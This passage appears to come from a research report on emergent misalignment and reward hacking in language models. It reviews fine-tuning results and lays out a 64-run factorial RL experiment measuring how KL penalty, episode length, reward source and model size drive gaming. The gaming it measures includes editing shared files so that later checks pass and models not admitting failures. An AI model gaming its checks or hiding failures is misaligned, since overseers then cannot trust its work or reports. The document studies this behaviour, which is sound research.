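*Overtrained, Not Misaligned* fine-tuned 12 open models on insecure code for about 40 steps, with two seeds each, and tested them about every five steps. Two of the twelve became broadly misaligned with both seeds, and three more with one. Misalignment usually appeared after the models had mostly learned the task. At the last checkpoint without significant misalignment, they had learned an average of 93 per cent of it.

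The timing of misalignment is evidence against the pretraining prediction. Larger models generally became misaligned sooner. The last safe checkpoint was step 8 in both runs of DeepSeek-V3.1 (671 billion parameters), steps 12 and 24 in a 235-billion-parameter Qwen model, step 28 in a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, and step 32 in a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model. But the DeepSeek base model, which is the same size as DeepSeek-V3.1 and has no chat training, stayed safe until step 36 in the one run where it became misaligned. Chat training may therefore matter as much as size. These comparisons include only runs that became misaligned, and the learning rate differed between models.

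Stopping early worked much less well when the training data resembled the test. All 12 models fine-tuned on reckless medical advice became misaligned, on average 39 per cent of the way through training. No stopping point avoided misalignment while keeping 90 per cent of the task performance.

These results all come from supervised fine-tuning on bad examples, and reinforcement learning could behave differently. The medical runs by Mahmoud and colleagues suggest that the reward matters more than model size in reinforcement learning. The 7-billion-parameter model's score on an independent health benchmark peaked at step 200 under the weak verifier and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, while under the strong verifier it was still rising at the end of the run. Exploitation grew about as much in all three model sizes, but the largest had 32 billion parameters, far below the 200 billion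 at which misalignment from insecure code became consistent.

### Changing episode length and nothing else

Episode length is the hardest of the four factors to control. The developer can only set a maximum, because the model can stop writing before reaching it, as *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) notes. Longer tasks also tend to contain more parts that have to work together, so an experiment with short and long tasks would also compare different skills.

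A better method gives every model the same sessions, each with eight small programming problems and a shared folder of files. Every problem gets a score of 0 or 1. In the long-episode arm, the text a model writes for each problem gets credit for the scores on all eight, while in the short-episode arm it gets credit only for the score on that problem. An early action that makes a later check easier to pass, such as editing a shared file, is therefore rewarded for doing so only in the long-episode arm. The tasks, the amount of text and the number of scores are the same in both arms.

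The amount of useful feedback still differs. Chen, Wang and Qu (2026), in *The Horizon Gap*, a survey of 1,547 papers, observe that a single final reward becomes less informative as tasks get longer. In the long-episode arm, the score on one problem is mixed with seven others, which makes updates noisier and learning slower. The developer can add matching noise to the short-episode arm:

$$A_i^{\text{long}} = \sum_{j=1}^{8} (r_j - \bar r_j), \qquad A_i^{\text{short}} = (r_i - \bar r_i) + \sum_{j \neq i} (r'_j - \bar r_j)$$

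Here A_i is the credit given to the text for problem i, r_j is the score on problem j, r̄_j is the average score on that problem over many sessions, and r′_j is the score on the same problem in another session. The scores r′_j make the credit about equally noisy, but the text for problem i had no influence on them, so on average they teach the model almost nothing.

The KL divergence also adds up over tokens, so if the drift per token is the same, an episode eight times as long has eight times the divergence. Giving both arms the same sessions removes this difference. The long-episode arm should use the sum of the eight scores, as above, because averaging them would make the penalty eight times as strong relative to the reward.

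One arm may still drift faster than the other during training. The early language-model recipe that Lambert describes prevented this by adjusting β after every step to hold the divergence near a target:

$$\beta_{t+1} = \beta_t\,(1 + 0.1\,e_t)$$

where e_t is the relative distance from the target, limited to ±0.2. Comparing saved models that happen to have the same divergence is cheaper but less reliable, because the divergence may itself be a result of the episode length.

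### An experiment with 64 runs

The experiment below combines these crossings. Its levels are:

| Factor | −1 | +1 |
|---|---|---|
| K, KL penalty | β = 0 | β = 0.04 |
| L, episode length | Credit for all eight problems | Credit for one problem |
| V, source of the reward | A small language model as judge | A test suite |
| S, model size | 1 to 1.5 billion parameters | 7 to 8 billion parameters |

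If the implicit restraint that Wang and colleagues estimated (β₀ ≈ 0.0065) applies here, the total restraint is about seven times as large under the strong penalty as under the weak one. The judge and the test suite should both give rewards of 0 or 1, because a larger reward scale would weaken the penalty.

The developer should also check both rewards against answers of known quality before training. Arunkumar and colleagues calculate how often a reward prefers the worse of two answers. This error rate ranged from 0 to about 0.5, or chance level, across their rewards. Here, the judge might have an error rate near 0.2 and the test suite one below 0.05. In their experiments, rewards that were too generous did two to three times as much damage as rewards that were too harsh, for the same amount of error, although the ratio is uncertain.

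Each size needs two base models, for example Qwen2.5 with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters and Llama 3 with 1 and 8 billion. The family then becomes a fifth factor, F, coded −1 for Qwen and +1 for Llama. A half fraction of the 32 combinations has 16:

| K | L | V | Small model | Large model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | −1 | −1 | Llama | Qwen |
| +1 | −1 | −1 | Qwen | Llama |
| −1 | +1 | −1 | Qwen | Llama |
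| +1 | +1 | −1 | Llama | Qwen |
| −1 | −1 | +1 | Qwen | Llama |
| +1 | −1 | +1 | Llama | Qwen |
| −1 | +1 | +1 | Llama | Qwen |
| +1 | +1 | +1 | Qwen | Llama |

The defining relation is I = KLVSF, so the design has resolution V. The most important aliases are

$$KV = LSF, \quad LV = KSF, \quad KS = LVF, \quad L = KVSF, \quad LF = KVS$$

This design is safer than using the eight-combination fraction in both families, which would also need 16 combinations but would alias episode length with the three-factor interaction KVS. In the mathematics experiment by Ackermann and colleagues, KVS was −11 points, nearly as large as the penalty's main effect. This design instead aliases KVS with the interaction between episode length and family, which is much less important.

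The remaining risk is that the four base models respond differently to episode length in a way that neither size nor family explains. Such a difference would look like an interaction between the penalty and the reward.

Four seeds per combination make 64 runs. K, L and V are each at their high level in half of every base model's runs, so a model's peculiarities mainly affect the estimated effect of size, which depends on only two models per size.

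Training lasts 500 steps, long enough to show a late decline like the one on the health benchmark. The developer saves each model at steps 0, 25, 50, 100, 200, 300, 400 and 500 and tests it on new problems with a separate, larger test suite. The primary outcome is the share of rewarded answers that fail this suite. The other outcomes are the share of all answers that are gamed, the share of failures that the model admits when asked, task success and KL divergence per token.

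Before training, the developer registers KV, LV and KS at step 500 as the three primary contrasts. The analysis keeps every interaction and estimates σ from the variation between seeds within each combination, which gives 48 degrees of freedom. Testing each contrast at the 1.7 per cent level keeps the overall chance of a false positive below 5 per cent. The developer should also register how to treat runs that collapse, since excluding them would unbalance the design.

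If σ is 18.5 points, the experiment has an 80 per cent chance of detecting a contrast of 15 points. If σ is 4.7 points, as in the steadiest of the Countdown experiments, it has the same chance of detecting a contrast of about 4 points. The 95 per cent margin of error on the penalty's effect with a verifiable reward would be about 13 points at the higher σ and 3 points at the lower. Only the smaller margin would justify dropping the penalty if it showed no benefit.

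If any primary contrast is significant, the developer follows up by training the eight combinations missing from the Qwen family, with four seeds each. These 32 runs complete the full factorial in that family and separate all the interactions among the four main factors. If episode length matters, the developer uses another 32 runs to cross it with the reward in both small models, while a controller holds the KL divergence at the same target.

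The compute needed is uncertain because published figures differ. For 500 training steps, the runs by Wang and colleagues imply about 36 GPU-hours with a 1.7-billion-parameter model, while timings from Ackermann and colleagues imply about 8 with a 1.5-billion-parameter model. If the larger models need five times as much, the 64 runs would take between 1,600 and 6,900 GPU-hours. Both sets of follow-up runs would bring the total to 128 runs and up to about 11,500 GPU-hours on these estimates, compared with 16,000 for a single ScaleRL ablation. Long sessions and the judge could add to the total.
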